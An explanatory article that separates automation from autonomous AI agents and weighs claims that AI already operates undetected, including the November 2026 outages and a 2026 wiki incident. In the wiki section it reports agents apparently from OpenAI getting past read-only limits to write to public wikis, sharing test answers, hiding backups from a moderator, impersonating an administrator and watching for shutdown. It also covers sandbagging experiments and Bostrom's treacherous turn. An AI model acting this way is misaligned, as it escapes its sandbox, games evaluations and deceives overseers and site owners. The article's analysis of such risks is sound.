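# Could AI Systems Already Be Operating Undetected? Telling Autonomous AI Activity from Ordinary Automation

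## What would it mean for an AI to be operating undetected?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system operates undetected when it acts in the world and someone with good reason to know that an AI is at work does not know. For decades people could only speculate about this, but there are now records that bear on part of the question. Companies sell programs that browse websites, write and run code and fill in forms with little supervision. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported researchers' finding that such programs had posted on a German wiki for about two months.

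The phrase "operating undetected" is loose enough to cover both a student handing in a chatbot's essay and a machine with its own plans that nobody has noticed. Anyone weighing evidence has to know which of these cases it is meant to support.

### A script, a recommender and an agent

Take a small job: getting last month's unemployment rate from the website of a national statistics office.

Ordinary automation means software that follows steps a programmer fixed in advance, including scheduled jobs and most spam bots. For example, a programmer might write a script that requests an office's web page on the first of every month, copies the number in the second row of a table and saves it. If the office moves the table, the script fails or saves the wrong number every month until a person repairs it.

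A recommendation system, the software that orders a news feed or picks the next video, ranks items and would not fetch the number. It uses past clicks to estimate how likely each visitor is to click on each item, then puts the likeliest on top. On the statistics office's site, it might show the unemployment page to someone who has just read about wages. The software would have derived that rule from the clicks, without anyone writing it. A recommender can shape what millions of people read, but it only ranks items and has no way to register an account or write a post.

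An agent does the job differently again, using a language model (a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text) and software that turns some of the model's output into actions. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The software sends the model the request and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model produces either a final answer or a call to a tool, such as a search engine or a browser. If it calls a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back, repeating the cycle until the model produces an answer. To find the unemployment rate, an agent might run a search, open the statistics office's page, find that the table has moved, and then get the number from the first paragraph of a press release. No programmer specified the step of checking the press release. This flexibility also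 makes agents hard to predict, because the model can take a route that its users would have forbidden had they thought of it.

Many programs fall between simple scripts and agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a program a "workflow" if it calls a language model at set points in a predefined order, and an "agent" only if the model determines what happens next. A spammer's script can call a language model for a new paragraph every ten seconds without being an agent in this sense. Fluent machine-written text on a web page therefore does not show that an agent posted it.

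An agent has a developer, which trains the model, and an operator, which starts the agent and gives it its task. These are often different companies, but a developer that tests or trains its own model is also the operator. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical score and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes a great many attempts, so a developer can be running large numbers of agents that no customer started. Developers commonly confine these runs to a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a program can reach, for instance by blocking all but a few websites.

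### What "autonomous" runs together

People who call an AI autonomous may mean that it chose its own steps, acted without permission, or had its own aim. One of these can easily be true without the others.

The requirement that an AI choose its own steps is easy to satisfy. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* that even a thermostat manages its narrow task without help or direction. For agents, autonomy is a matter of degree. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by what is left for the user to do. At the lowest, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for pieces of it, and at the highest, the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. An agent is steered when a person chooses or approves its steps while it runs.

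Permission is a separate matter, and a fact about people. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, wrote rules for agents inside the oil company ExxonMobil and gave each agent two ratings, one for what it is able to do and one for what it may do. They compare it with an employee who could do a job alone and still has to ask first. At the fourth of their five levels of permission, people set the goals and limits beforehand and approve no individual action. An agent that stays within those limits has chosen every step and disobeyed nobody. If it goes outside them to finish the job, it has used unauthorised means, even though the task is exactly the one its operator assigned. An outside observer cannot read this off the behaviour, because the same visit to the same website may be allowed for one agent and forbidden to another. (The website's owner may object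 in either case. An operator can permit what a site owner prohibits.)

Definitions of an agent also differ on whose goals it pursues. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) collected seven definitions from computer science in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, including two that disagree on this. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, an early attempt to distinguish the two, Franklin and Graesser (1996) described an autonomous agent as acting "in pursuit of its own agenda". The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge (1999) described agents as acting autonomously to meet "their design objectives", which someone else sets. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the first idea strong autonomy and the second weak autonomy. Engineers' scales mostly use the weak sense. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), for example, the goal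 is a human's at every level, including the highest, and the machine takes over only the work of interpreting it and breaking it into tasks.

Breaking down a goal produces smaller goals that no person assigned. An agent looking for the unemployment rate may try to get an account on the statistics site, because the site shows its tables only to registered users. Nobody asked for an account, but it serves the assigned task. The boldest claims about hidden AI concern systems with aims of their own, meaning goals that no person assigned and that are not merely steps towards an assigned one. If the agent kept opening accounts after delivering the number, for no task at all, that would begin to look like a possible aim of its own, though it might also be a bug.

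### Undetected by whom?

Nearly everything a computer does on a network leaves a line in a log, a file where software records events as they happen. A website's log typically has one line per request, with the time, the page, the visitor's IP address and a short text called the User-Agent string. An IP address is the number that identifies a connection on the internet. It often shows which company's network or cloud provider's data centre a request came from, but not who was using the machine. The User-Agent string is a label the visiting software gives itself, and the software's author can make it anything.

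A site owner may have a complete record of an agent's visit and no way to tell that the visitor was an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI was at work. Only seven published stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges that a site owner could use to check a visitor. One product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could verify where they came from.

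The company that serves the model sees much more. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might spot AI systems beyond human control, explain that when an agent runs in a company's cloud, the model provider logs each call to the model and the organisation running the agent logs each use of a tool. They judge such an agent almost entirely opaque to anyone outside those two organisations. Even so, a developer with thousands of agents running may have complete logs that nobody reads. If the operator downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy, and runs it on his own machines, the developer receives no record.

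The public learns of an agent's activity only when one of these parties publishes, or when outside researchers find traces on open pages. "Undetected for two months" is therefore incomplete unless we know which party failed to detect the activity. The detection delay is the time from the first known act to the day a particular party recognised it as the work of an AI. It can be days for the developer and months for everyone else.

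An AI's activity can go undetected even when people see it, because they may mistake it for something familiar. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that the German wiki's administrator deleted the agents' pages, which looked like spam. OpenAI officials knew of the episode for weeks before the public did, according to a Reuters report relayed in Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* Finding activity that nobody saw requires more logging. If somebody saw the activity but misread it, investigators need to know what to look for, and they can reread the old records.

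Bollinger and colleagues add a case in which everyone knows the AI is there but its misconduct goes undetected. Suppose an institution gives an agent legitimate access to its purchasing system. Over months, the agent's decisions drift away from what the institution wants, but each one comes with a plausible justification.

### Five claims

People who say that AI is already operating undetected may be making any of these claims:

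1. People secretly use AI.
2. Agents exceed their permission unnoticed.
3. An agent runs with nobody in charge.
4. A model far stronger than any known one is in secret use.
5. A hidden AI pursues aims of its own.

The claims are ordered roughly by how much would have to be true for each to hold, but each claim doesn't necessarily imply the one before it. The fourth could hold even if a large staff fully controlled the machine, and the fifth could hold while an operator at the controls believed he was in charge.

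Secret use of AI requires only a person with access and a reason to keep quiet. The AI may be an ordinary chatbot that does nothing between questions. The provider has the evidence of its use in account details, payment records and stored conversations. An outsider sees only the finished text or image, without a label.

The second claim is true only if several conditions hold at once. An agent must have tools and a task that some forbidden action would help it complete, the sandbox or the rules must fail to stop it, and whoever monitors it must miss what happened. The logs of the site it visited would show its requests, and the operator's systems would hold a record of the task, the instructions and the steps. Comparing the two would settle most disputes. An outsider who has only the site's log can show that automated visitors came, and perhaps that they were agents. But he can't tell whether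 they exceeded anyone's permission, because he hasn't seen their instructions, unless the agents happened to write about them in public.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes an AI agent acting on its own from a delegate by whether anyone retains authority over what it pursues. By that standard, an agent is on its own if its owner has given up all control, even if the owner wrote its goals. It is still a delegate if the owner can revoke those goals. A forgotten agent that its operator could switch off tomorrow would therefore count as a delegate, which seems right, even though nobody is watching it.

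Bollinger and colleagues write that such an agent would need computing hardware, access to a model, memory that lasts between sessions, tools and money. They estimate that a very active agent would output about 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day, which cost around $75 at the OpenAI prices they used. An agent that rents its model over the internet can run from an ordinary laptop, but it needs an account, payments and steady traffic to a provider that can cut it off. An open-weight model on the agent's own or stolen hardware would leave fewer traces. If an operator hides well, outside observers see the same thing they would see if it did not exist.

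Whether a secret model far more capable than the known ones could exist depends mainly on whether people could keep it secret. Its builders would need chips, electricity, engineers and money, and everyone involved would have to stay silent. Evidence of such a model would include purchases and power use that no announced project explains, researchers who vanish from public view, and results that no known model could have produced. Bollinger and colleagues name unusual changes in a laboratory's hiring and procurement as possible signs of an agent that has escaped its developer's control, but a secret project ordered by the laboratory's own managers would produce the same signs.

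The last claim, which is the strongest, requires a system with a goal that nobody gave it, the ability to pursue that goal, and concealment good enough to work against every party that holds a log. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that a related idea, "loss of control", requires both the capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and it records wide disagreement among experts about how likely this is. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain. That is closer to the third claim than to the fifth, since a system could escape everyone's control while still working on the task it was given. Evidence that a system had its own goal would have to be behaviour that persists when the task changes or ends, resources gathered that no assigned task could use,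 or effort spent at the expense of the assigned work.

People often treat evidence for one of the weaker claims as evidence for a stronger one. Suppose a forum owner finds a thousand new posts in fluent prose, from accounts that reply to one another and return under new names when she deletes them. A script can produce the volume, a language model called by that script can write the prose, and a person or a few more lines of script can bring the accounts back, so the posts don't by themselves show that an AI is acting on its own. Even if an investigator establishes that AI agents chose these steps themselves, an operator may have told them to keep posting whatever happened. In that case, the agents exceeded only the forum owner's permission.

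Concealment also doesn't show that an agent has goals of its own, because hiding helps with almost any task that somebody might interrupt. The power-seeking agent that Bollinger and colleagues imagine copies itself to outside servers to avoid being shut down, but it preserves itself as a means to whatever goal it already has. If a person assigned that goal, the case does not meet the fifth claim. For each observation, the forum owner has to ask whether she would have expected it if only the weaker claim were true. If so, the observation gives her no reason to accept the stronger one, however strange it looks.

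## What has been claimed about hidden AI, and what did the claims rest on?

On 16 November 2026, Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, suggested on television that artificial intelligence might have caused a series of computer failures. Most claims about hidden AI are hard to check, but this one was easier because several of the affected organisations published their own explanations.

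### The outages of November 2026

Four organisations had trouble within five days. Microsoft's email service went down on Thursday 12 November for almost 24 hours. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, grounded nearly all departing flights for about five hours. On Monday JPMorgan Chase's banking systems faltered and United Airlines reported an outage.

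Mullin first asked CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. According to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026), he said its officials saw no sign of an attack and called the incidents "all individually unrelated". He then asked a contact in the technology industry, whom he declined to name but said was not Elon Musk. PJ Media's *DHS Secretary Mullin’s Theory About the Recent Outages Is Kind of Unsettling* (2026) quotes Mullin repeating the contact's answer: "I believe it's SI", because existing programs "aren't designed to work as fast as SI is". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The contact's theory is that a company installs a program that can write code, the program starts to fix itself, and each fix forces changes elsewhere until older systems can't keep up. Mullin said this "kind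 of makes sense to me".

So "I believe" were the contact's words. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) printed them as Mullin's own belief, under a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets "under attack from rogue AI". By noon the next day, an anonymous person's guess had become something close to a government admission. The same article reports Mullin's "98% certainty" that there was no cyberattack.

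The theory is about coding tools that companies install on purpose and that then do damage, not about a hidden AI. It doesn't require an agent with nobody in charge, or one with its own aims, though a viewer who heard the word "superintelligence" might understandably think it does.

Microsoft had already denied any such connection. "This was a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents," it said on the Friday, blaming an earlier upgrade of network capacity, in a statement reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says day-long outage triggered by technical issue*. According to its preliminary report three days later, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, a fix that Microsoft began to deploy in July introduced a defect into a networking gateway's software. The defect did no visible harm for over three months. Then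 an unrelated problem took nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity offline, and a routine switch-over sent traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service, through the same gateway. At peak US hours, the extra load triggered the defect. Servers froze, and their requests went to the remaining servers, which froze too. More than 80% had stopped responding in under two hours.

That account explains the timing without any AI. A coding tool could in principle have written the July fix, and the only evidence against this is Microsoft's denial.

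The FAA's failure could be traced to a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris, the contractor that runs the agency's telecommunications network, was replacing a copper line with fibre. Data then flooded the network at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and old equipment became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that mainly handle high-altitude flights. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network settled once L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where equipment had changed about three weeks earlier. Recovery after blocking the suspected source is better evidence of the cause than a press statement.

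On 30 November L3Harris (2026) attributed the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, which the switch to fibre had made worse. L3Harris has an interest in that finding. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sold the new device, says it worked as configured, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. L3Harris also did not explain why 68 devices of the same model had run without causing similar trouble, as 97.1 The River's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) notes. The unresolved questions concern which equipment was at fault and why.

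One better reason to suspect AI at the FAA was that the agency had extended SMART, an AI tool for planning routes, to the whole country on 10 November, three days before the ground stop, as The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin’s Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories* pointed out. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that SMART runs separately from the systems controllers use. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Representative Rick Larsen found the agency's assurances about the tool insufficient because aviation unions were giving a different account. The unions may be right that SMART affects controllers' work more than the FAA admits, but linking a route planner to a flood of data from Arkansas would still take much more evidence. Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* adds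 that the telecommunications network has no connection to the internet, which makes an intrusion by an outside agent even less likely.

Chase gave the least detailed explanation of the three. Its spokesman blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", according to Associated Press' *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (2026). An FBI official traced the trouble to a software release from that same Monday, according to a Fox Business report that Lichtenberg cites. Steve Beaty, a computer scientist at MSU Denver, cautioned in Denver7's *Chase identifies cause of banking outage as Colorado customers report ATM problems* that it was probably too early for the bank to know everything. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) lists reported causes for the other three failures but none for United's. It found no report of evidence tying any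 of the incidents to malicious AI activity.

People were persuaded mostly by the timing. "I don't always believe in coincidences until I'm proven wrong," Mullin said, and PJ Media relays industry experts who told the New York Post that the timing was no coincidence. But part of the wave was one failure counted several times. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank also reported trouble on Monday, but Chase said that other banks had slowed only in transactions with Chase, and Associated Press reported that Bank of America's and Citigroup's own services were working. Later that week, news broke that hackers had reached some of Chase's marketing data. *Chase Bank customers may be affected after hackers access marketing data* (Boggs, 2026) reports that Chase called the breach unrelated to the outage, but anyone collecting signs of a campaign would have included it.

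To know whether four failures in five days is surprising, one needs to know how often such failures happen, and neither Mullin nor his contact gave a rate. It matters a great deal. Suppose that large failures strike independently of one another, with an average of $\lambda$ in any five days. The chance of four or more in one five-day spell is then

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2} + \frac{\lambda^3}{6}\right).$$

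If such failures come once a week on average, $\lambda$ is 5/7 and the chance of four or more in a given five-day spell is about 0.6%. A year has 73 separate five-day spells, so the chance that at least one contains four or more failures is about 36%. If failures come once a fortnight, the yearly chance is about 4%. Letting a spell start on any day raises both yearly chances. So whether the cluster is unremarkable or rather striking depends on the failure rate, which nobody supplied, and on what counts as a "large" failure, which people tend to decide after seeing the cluster.

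Earlier cases at least show that big failures can have small causes. A single corrupted file led to a nationwide halt to US departures in January 2023, according to AVweb's *NOTAM System Outage Halts U.S. Flights*. In March 2026, JetBlue asked for a ground stop of its own flights because of what it called "a brief system outage", according to ABC News' *JetBlue flights to resume after request for ground stop, FAA says* (2026). After the July 2024 outage, the AI critic Gary Marcus emphasized in *Don’t look up* that one bug could take down airlines, banks and retailers together.

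In 2026 Marcus had the same intuition as Mullin's contact and told Lichtenberg that he doubted the public was getting "full candor". He has a point, since nearly all the evidence comes from organisations with reputations to protect. He suggested that outside researchers examine public logs as a remedy. The contact's theory about the FAA was half right, because new technology did overwhelm old systems that couldn't keep up with it, but that technology was networking equipment, not AI.

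### "AGI has been achieved internally"

Before Mullin's contact, there was a rumour about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In September 2023 an anonymous X account called Jimmy Apples, which some followers credited with earlier accurate leaks about OpenAI, posted that "AGI has been achieved internally". About a week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same words on Reddit. He then edited the comment to say he was joking and that nobody would announce AGI in a Reddit comment.

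The rumour might have ended there if OpenAI's board had not dismissed Altman in November. He returned within days. On 22 November Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. It linked the letter to a project called Q*. Reuters had two unnamed sources and had not seen the letter. The only specific ability it described was solving mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. The Verge then cited an unnamed source who said the board had never received such a letter.

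OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company said the review had found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI released only a summary of the report, so outsiders cannot fully check the company's account. In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released the result as o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

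The rumour was right that OpenAI had an important unreleased method. About ten months after the Reuters story, OpenAI released o1, a product based on that method. o1 was much better than its predecessors at mathematics and programming, but it plainly could not do most intellectual work. The episode supports the modest claim that laboratories have better methods than the public knows of, but it is little evidence that a far stronger model is in secret use today.

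The rumour was also hard to dispel, because a company that had secretly built AGI would deny it. Believers could therefore discount any denial and treat Altman's joke as a confession. Heaven's *Najodmevnejša teorija zarote sodobnega časa*, the Slovenian version of an MIT Technology Review essay, compares belief in the coming of AGI to a conspiracy theory and mentions that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI". This helps explain why so many readers were receptive to an anonymous five-word post, but it is not evidence either way about what OpenAI had built.

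### The dead internet theory

In January 2021, a user called IlluminatiPirate posted a long essay on a small forum, Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe, arguing that most of the internet was fake. IlluminatiPirate claimed that the internet had "died" around 2016 or 2017, that bots and machine-written material had since largely replaced human activity, and that the US government and large companies were using them to manipulate the population. Kaitlyn Tiffany brought the theory to a wide audience in The Atlantic that August.

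Its evidence was largely a familiar feeling that the same jokes and arguments kept reappearing, along with near-identical posts from different accounts that attracted thousands of likes. But people copy one another, and recommendation systems promote whatever was popular before. Simple scripts and paid human "click farms" can produce the remaining posts and likes. All of these were common by 2016, so repetition is weak evidence of AI.

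The date, 2016, is a more serious problem. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017. OpenAI's GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs, came in 2019. If machines were writing most of the internet's conversation in 2016, someone must have had secret technology years ahead of the published work. The forum post offered no evidence that anyone did.

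The large share of web traffic that comes from bots is weak evidence of hidden AI. The security company Imperva, which sells protection against bots, reported in 2025 that automated visitors made up 51% of all web traffic in 2024. But it had also put the share at just over half for 2016, so the majority in 2024 was not a sign of new AI. Most of the software counted, which includes search engine crawlers, scrapers and attack tools, doesn't talk to anyone. A single crawler can still add a lot of traffic by fetching a thousand pages a minute.

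The dead internet theory has proved most accurate about machine-written text. The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector over 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and 2025 and classed about half of those from late 2024 as mainly machine-written. It also found that most articles ranking in Google's results were still written by people, which suggests that many of the machine-written ones have few readers. These findings depend on the detector's accuracy. Sam Altman wrote in September 2025 that he had never taken the theory seriously, but that many accounts on X now seemed to be run by language models.

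People now often use "dead internet" to mean a web filling up with cheap generated text. The original 2021 theory claimed that this had already happened, in secret and under central direction. The flood of generated text came later, from a great many people using products that anyone could buy, mostly to get clicks. It therefore doesn't support the original theory's specific claims.

### The AI that would hide

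The claims so far point to something, be it an outage or a strange post. Another argument needs no observation at all. It has a well-known form in Ian McDonald's novel *River of Gods* (2004), where a character remarks that an AI smart enough to pass a Turing test is smart enough to know to fail it. (In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.)

Philosophers and computer scientists have worked out the reasoning more carefully. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) explains why self-preservation serves almost any goal. Nick Bostrom built on this in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that an AI that is still weak but understands its situation will cooperate, because it will see that people would shut it down or alter it if its abilities or plans alarmed them. It may under-report its progress and deliberately fail the harder tests until it is strong enough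 that nobody can stop it. Bostrom called the moment when it stops pretending the "treacherous turn".

Bostrom was warning about systems that people might build, and in particular about trusting good behaviour during testing. Online essayists go further, arguing that training a large model produces abilities its developers did not plan, so one of those abilities could be the understanding that Bostrom describes. They say the first model to have it would hide at once, and we would then see only ordinary chatbots and bugs, as we do now.

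Experimental evidence supports one step in this argument, that a model can hide what it can do when it has a reason to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, reported that several models deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after coming across a document saying that a high score would lead developers to remove their mathematical ability. But the experimenters had written that document, and they caught the models by comparing scores with and without it. The models also showed no ability to escape, obtain computing power or remain hidden from everyone for months, all of which the essayists' version requires for the AI to act in the world.

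The argument correctly treats a clean test result as weaker evidence when the system may know it is being tested. But the only support it offers for a hidden AI existing now is the lack of traces, and a defender can easily explain away a failed search. When searches of network logs and power records find nothing, the defender can say that the AI edits logs and needs less power than we thought. Each explanation assumes another ability for which nobody has any evidence.

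### People taken for machines

The opposite mistake, taking a hidden person for a machine, is much older. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the court of Maria Theresa in Vienna a life-sized figure in Turkish dress that played chess and usually won. Before a game, he opened the doors of its cabinet so that spectators could see the clockwork. A strong player sat inside on a sliding seat, which let him stay out of sight as one door closed and another opened. The figure, known as the Mechanical Turk, toured Europe and America under several owners, and a fire destroyed it in 1854.

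Many people suspected that the machine hid a human player. Edgar Allan Poe argued for this in *Maelzel's Chess Player* (1836), partly because he thought a true machine would win every game. He was right about the hidden player, but that reason was bad, since the chess programs of the 1970s were true machines and still lost games to people. Poe relied on an assumption about what machines must be like, as people do today when they decide that a post is too fluent or too odd to have come from a person.

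Modern cases of human work being passed off as AI usually involve investors. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million for software that he said used AI to complete online purchases. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors, many in the Philippines, filled in the forms by hand. Customers got a completed order either way, so they could not have discovered this by using the app. Readers of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, had similar difficulty telling whether a post came from an AI or a person.

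Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where cameras and sensors detect what a customer has taken, are a less clear case. The Information reported in 2024 that about 700 of every 1,000 sales had needed human review in 2022. Amazon disputed the figure and said its reviewers mostly labelled data to improve the system and checked only a small minority of purchases. In both accounts, software and people shared the work, but the accounts differ on how much each did.

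Claims that a supposed AI was really people also need checking. When the London start-up Builder.ai collapsed in May 2025, a claim spread on social media and then in the press that its AI had really been 700 engineers in India. Former employees told Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, that the company had openly employed many developers to build apps for customers, and that a separate team had built a real code-writing tool on top of commercial language models.

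## What did AI agents do on a German wiki before anyone reported it?

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, AI agents left about 18,000 posts on public wikis, most of them on DseWiki, a nearly dead German-language site for programmers. A moderator spent weeks deleting the pages, apparently as spam. The public did not learn that AI agents had written them until 4 September, when four outside researchers published the posts with an analysis. The four were Sydney Von Arx (who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale), Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen.

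The wiki's full name is DeutschesSoftwareEntwicklerWiki, or "German software developers' wiki". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* that it belongs to a group of wikis that Helmut Leitner runs from Graz, Austria, though newspapers called it a German website. The wiki is 25 years old. Anyone could edit it, but people had made only 20 edits in the previous ten years.

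### Seventeen seconds to answer

The agents were looking up statistics on the web under time limits. Each had a series of questions, usually five. It had plenty of time for the first, 15 minutes and 44 seconds in one case. A long break followed, in which the agent could search the web and run experiments without knowing what it would be asked next. It then had very little time for each remaining question. Cornelißen found limits of 65, 56 and 30 seconds in the posts, and later ones of 17, 14 and 13 seconds. The researchers suggest that the designers may have wanted agents to spend the break gathering whatever they might need.

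An agent working alone had to guess what that was. If the first question asked how common tobacco use was in the United States in 1990, the next might change the year, the country or the thing measured. Seventeen seconds is hardly enough to find a number on an unfamiliar statistics site. But many agents got questions that others had already answered, so one agent could tell another the next question and its answer. On 16 June, for example, one agent posted that the questions went from Georgia to Arkansas to Nevada, that it had 17 seconds for Nevada, and that the answer was 20,369. About twenty minutes later, another agent wrote that it had reached the Nevada question and "answered 20,369 instantly".

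Cornelißen considers the repeated questions a design error and the real trigger of the affair. That seems mostly right, since shared answers are of little use to agents that will never get the same questions. But the agents also shared links to useful sources and ways around their restrictions, which would have helped even if the questions had been new each time.

The developer had apparently meant the agents only to read the web, but they found a way to use their read access to write. They first tried on 11 May, on publictestwiki.com. On 24 May they succeeded on DseWiki and began posting lists of links useful for their tasks. For three weeks they did little else.

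Activity rose sharply on 16 June, when agents began addressing one another directly. Over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits, or nearly 1,900 a day. They asked for answers, pooled results and tried to find out which questions came next. One agent compressed part of a large American education data set and spread it over several pages so that other agents could use it. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which Larsen adds that agents sent out "lookahead parties" and set up regular signals to discover when they would be shut down.

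The agents had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days when they abruptly stopped on 22 June. They returned only on 1 and 2 July, for what *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes as a last flurry on a different topic.

Press figures vary. Many reports mention "more than 15,000" edits on DseWiki, but the researchers attribute about 17,000 edits there to agents. TechSpot counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages in the data the researchers published, including edits on other wikis. Some of the agents' text is permanently lost because DseWiki does not keep very short edits. The "two months" in headlines starts from the attempt on 11 May, but the agents were active on DseWiki itself over less than six weeks.

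### The moderator

The moderator first noticed the posts on 2 June, according to Business Today (2026), nine days after the agents' first success on the site. Taking them for spam was sensible, because in early June the agents were posting lists of links that a simple script could have produced. Spammers have long filled neglected wikis like this one with links, hoping to raise the linked sites' search rankings.

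From 16 June, the pages contained better clues. Agents wrote about deadlines and rounds of questions, replied to one another and used names such as OpenAIResearcher. But by then the moderator had far too much to read. The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening, removing about 100 a day at the peak, while the agents created about 400, Gulf News reports. The agents replaced the wiki's front page with their own links nine times, and the moderator restored it each time.

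On 19 June one of the agents noticed that pages were being deleted in alphabetical order. It warned the others and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that the page would be among the last deleted. A script could do this only if its author had foreseen that a moderator might delete pages alphabetically. But a human spammer could have thought of it on the spot, so the trick did not prove that an AI was at work.

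Some agents posed as one of the site's administrators, using an account with an almost identical name, and agents also searched the site for weaknesses they could exploit, according to the researchers' findings, reported in dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called the activity a hacking attempt, and that OpenAI disputed this.

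The moderator noticed the agents' pages within days and fought them for weeks, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* claims that nobody noticed until late August. If the moderator mistook the agents for spammers, the mistake did no harm, because deleting the pages was the right response to both. A site owner who only wants a clean site has little reason to ask what kind of software is creating the unwanted pages, so even diligent moderators can't be relied on to report this kind of activity.

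Leitner knew by the morning of 4 September, when he put a notice on the front page saying that the wiki had been the target of strong "AI-agentic activity" in recent months and that editors would now need a password. According to Krone's *Warum KI-Agenten Website aus Graz kapern wollten*, he later told the Austrian radio station Ö1 that a swarm of OpenAI agents had used several of his open wikis. It isn't clear from his remarks when he first realised that agents were responsible, so outsiders can't work out how long he took to detect them. The public's detection delay was 116 days, counting from 11 May.

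### Whose agents were they?

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in late August the researchers went looking for stray agents. They asked Kimi K3, a language model from a different developer, what kinds of websites might still let agents with restricted access post, and it suggested early wikis, among others. The researchers then had only public pages and server records to show who was behind the posts they found.

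They concluded that the agents belonged to OpenAI and were running inside the company. A prankster might instead have wanted people to believe that OpenAI's agents were out of control, or an outside customer might have paid to use OpenAI's models for their own project.

The agents used over 3,700 different names, about half of which referred to OpenAI. A prankster would choose such names, and a customer's agents might too, since models often know which company made them, though some from other companies have introduced themselves as ChatGPT. Many names also include a date, such as Mar26 or Jul3, that doesn't match the day the agent posted. The researchers infer that each agent had been told it was running on a different, randomly chosen date. A prankster would have had little reason to invent mismatched dates, but a customer building a test might assign random dates for the same reasons as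 OpenAI.

Of the roughly 17,000 agent edits on DseWiki, 98.5% came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service. OpenAI relies on Azure more than other leading developers do, which is slight evidence that the agents came from OpenAI. But anyone with a credit card can rent a machine on Azure, so the addresses don't rule out either rival.

When one of OpenAI's models opens a web page while browsing, the request comes from a tool called ChatGPT-User, whose IP addresses OpenAI publishes. After an edit from Azure, a request for the same page usually arrived from one of these addresses within minutes. The IP address is much stronger evidence than the name in a User-Agent string, because a visitor that wants to receive the page can't easily use somebody else's address. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from the tool's addresses in June alone. A prankster would have had to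 make ChatGPT open pages on the site nearly 13,000 times a day, unless he was running OpenAI's models himself as a customer. An ordinary customer could easily account for the requests.

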